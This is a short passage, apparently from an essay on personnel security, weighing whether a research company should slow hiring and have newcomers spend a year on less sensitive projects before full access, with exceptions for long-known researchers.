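With slower growth, each newcomer would have three experienced colleagues to learn from instead of one, and reviewers would have about a third as much work. The company could fill many of the openings with employees who had already spent a year on less sensitive projects, and could then consider their behaviour over that year as well as a background check.

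A waiting period would do little about people who turn against the company later, and it might delay the research the company most wants to finish. A leading researcher is also unlikely to accept a year of minor work if a competitor offers full access immediately. The company could make exceptions for researchers whom several of its own staff have worked with for years, since those colleagues can provide much of the evidence the waiting period is meant to produce.
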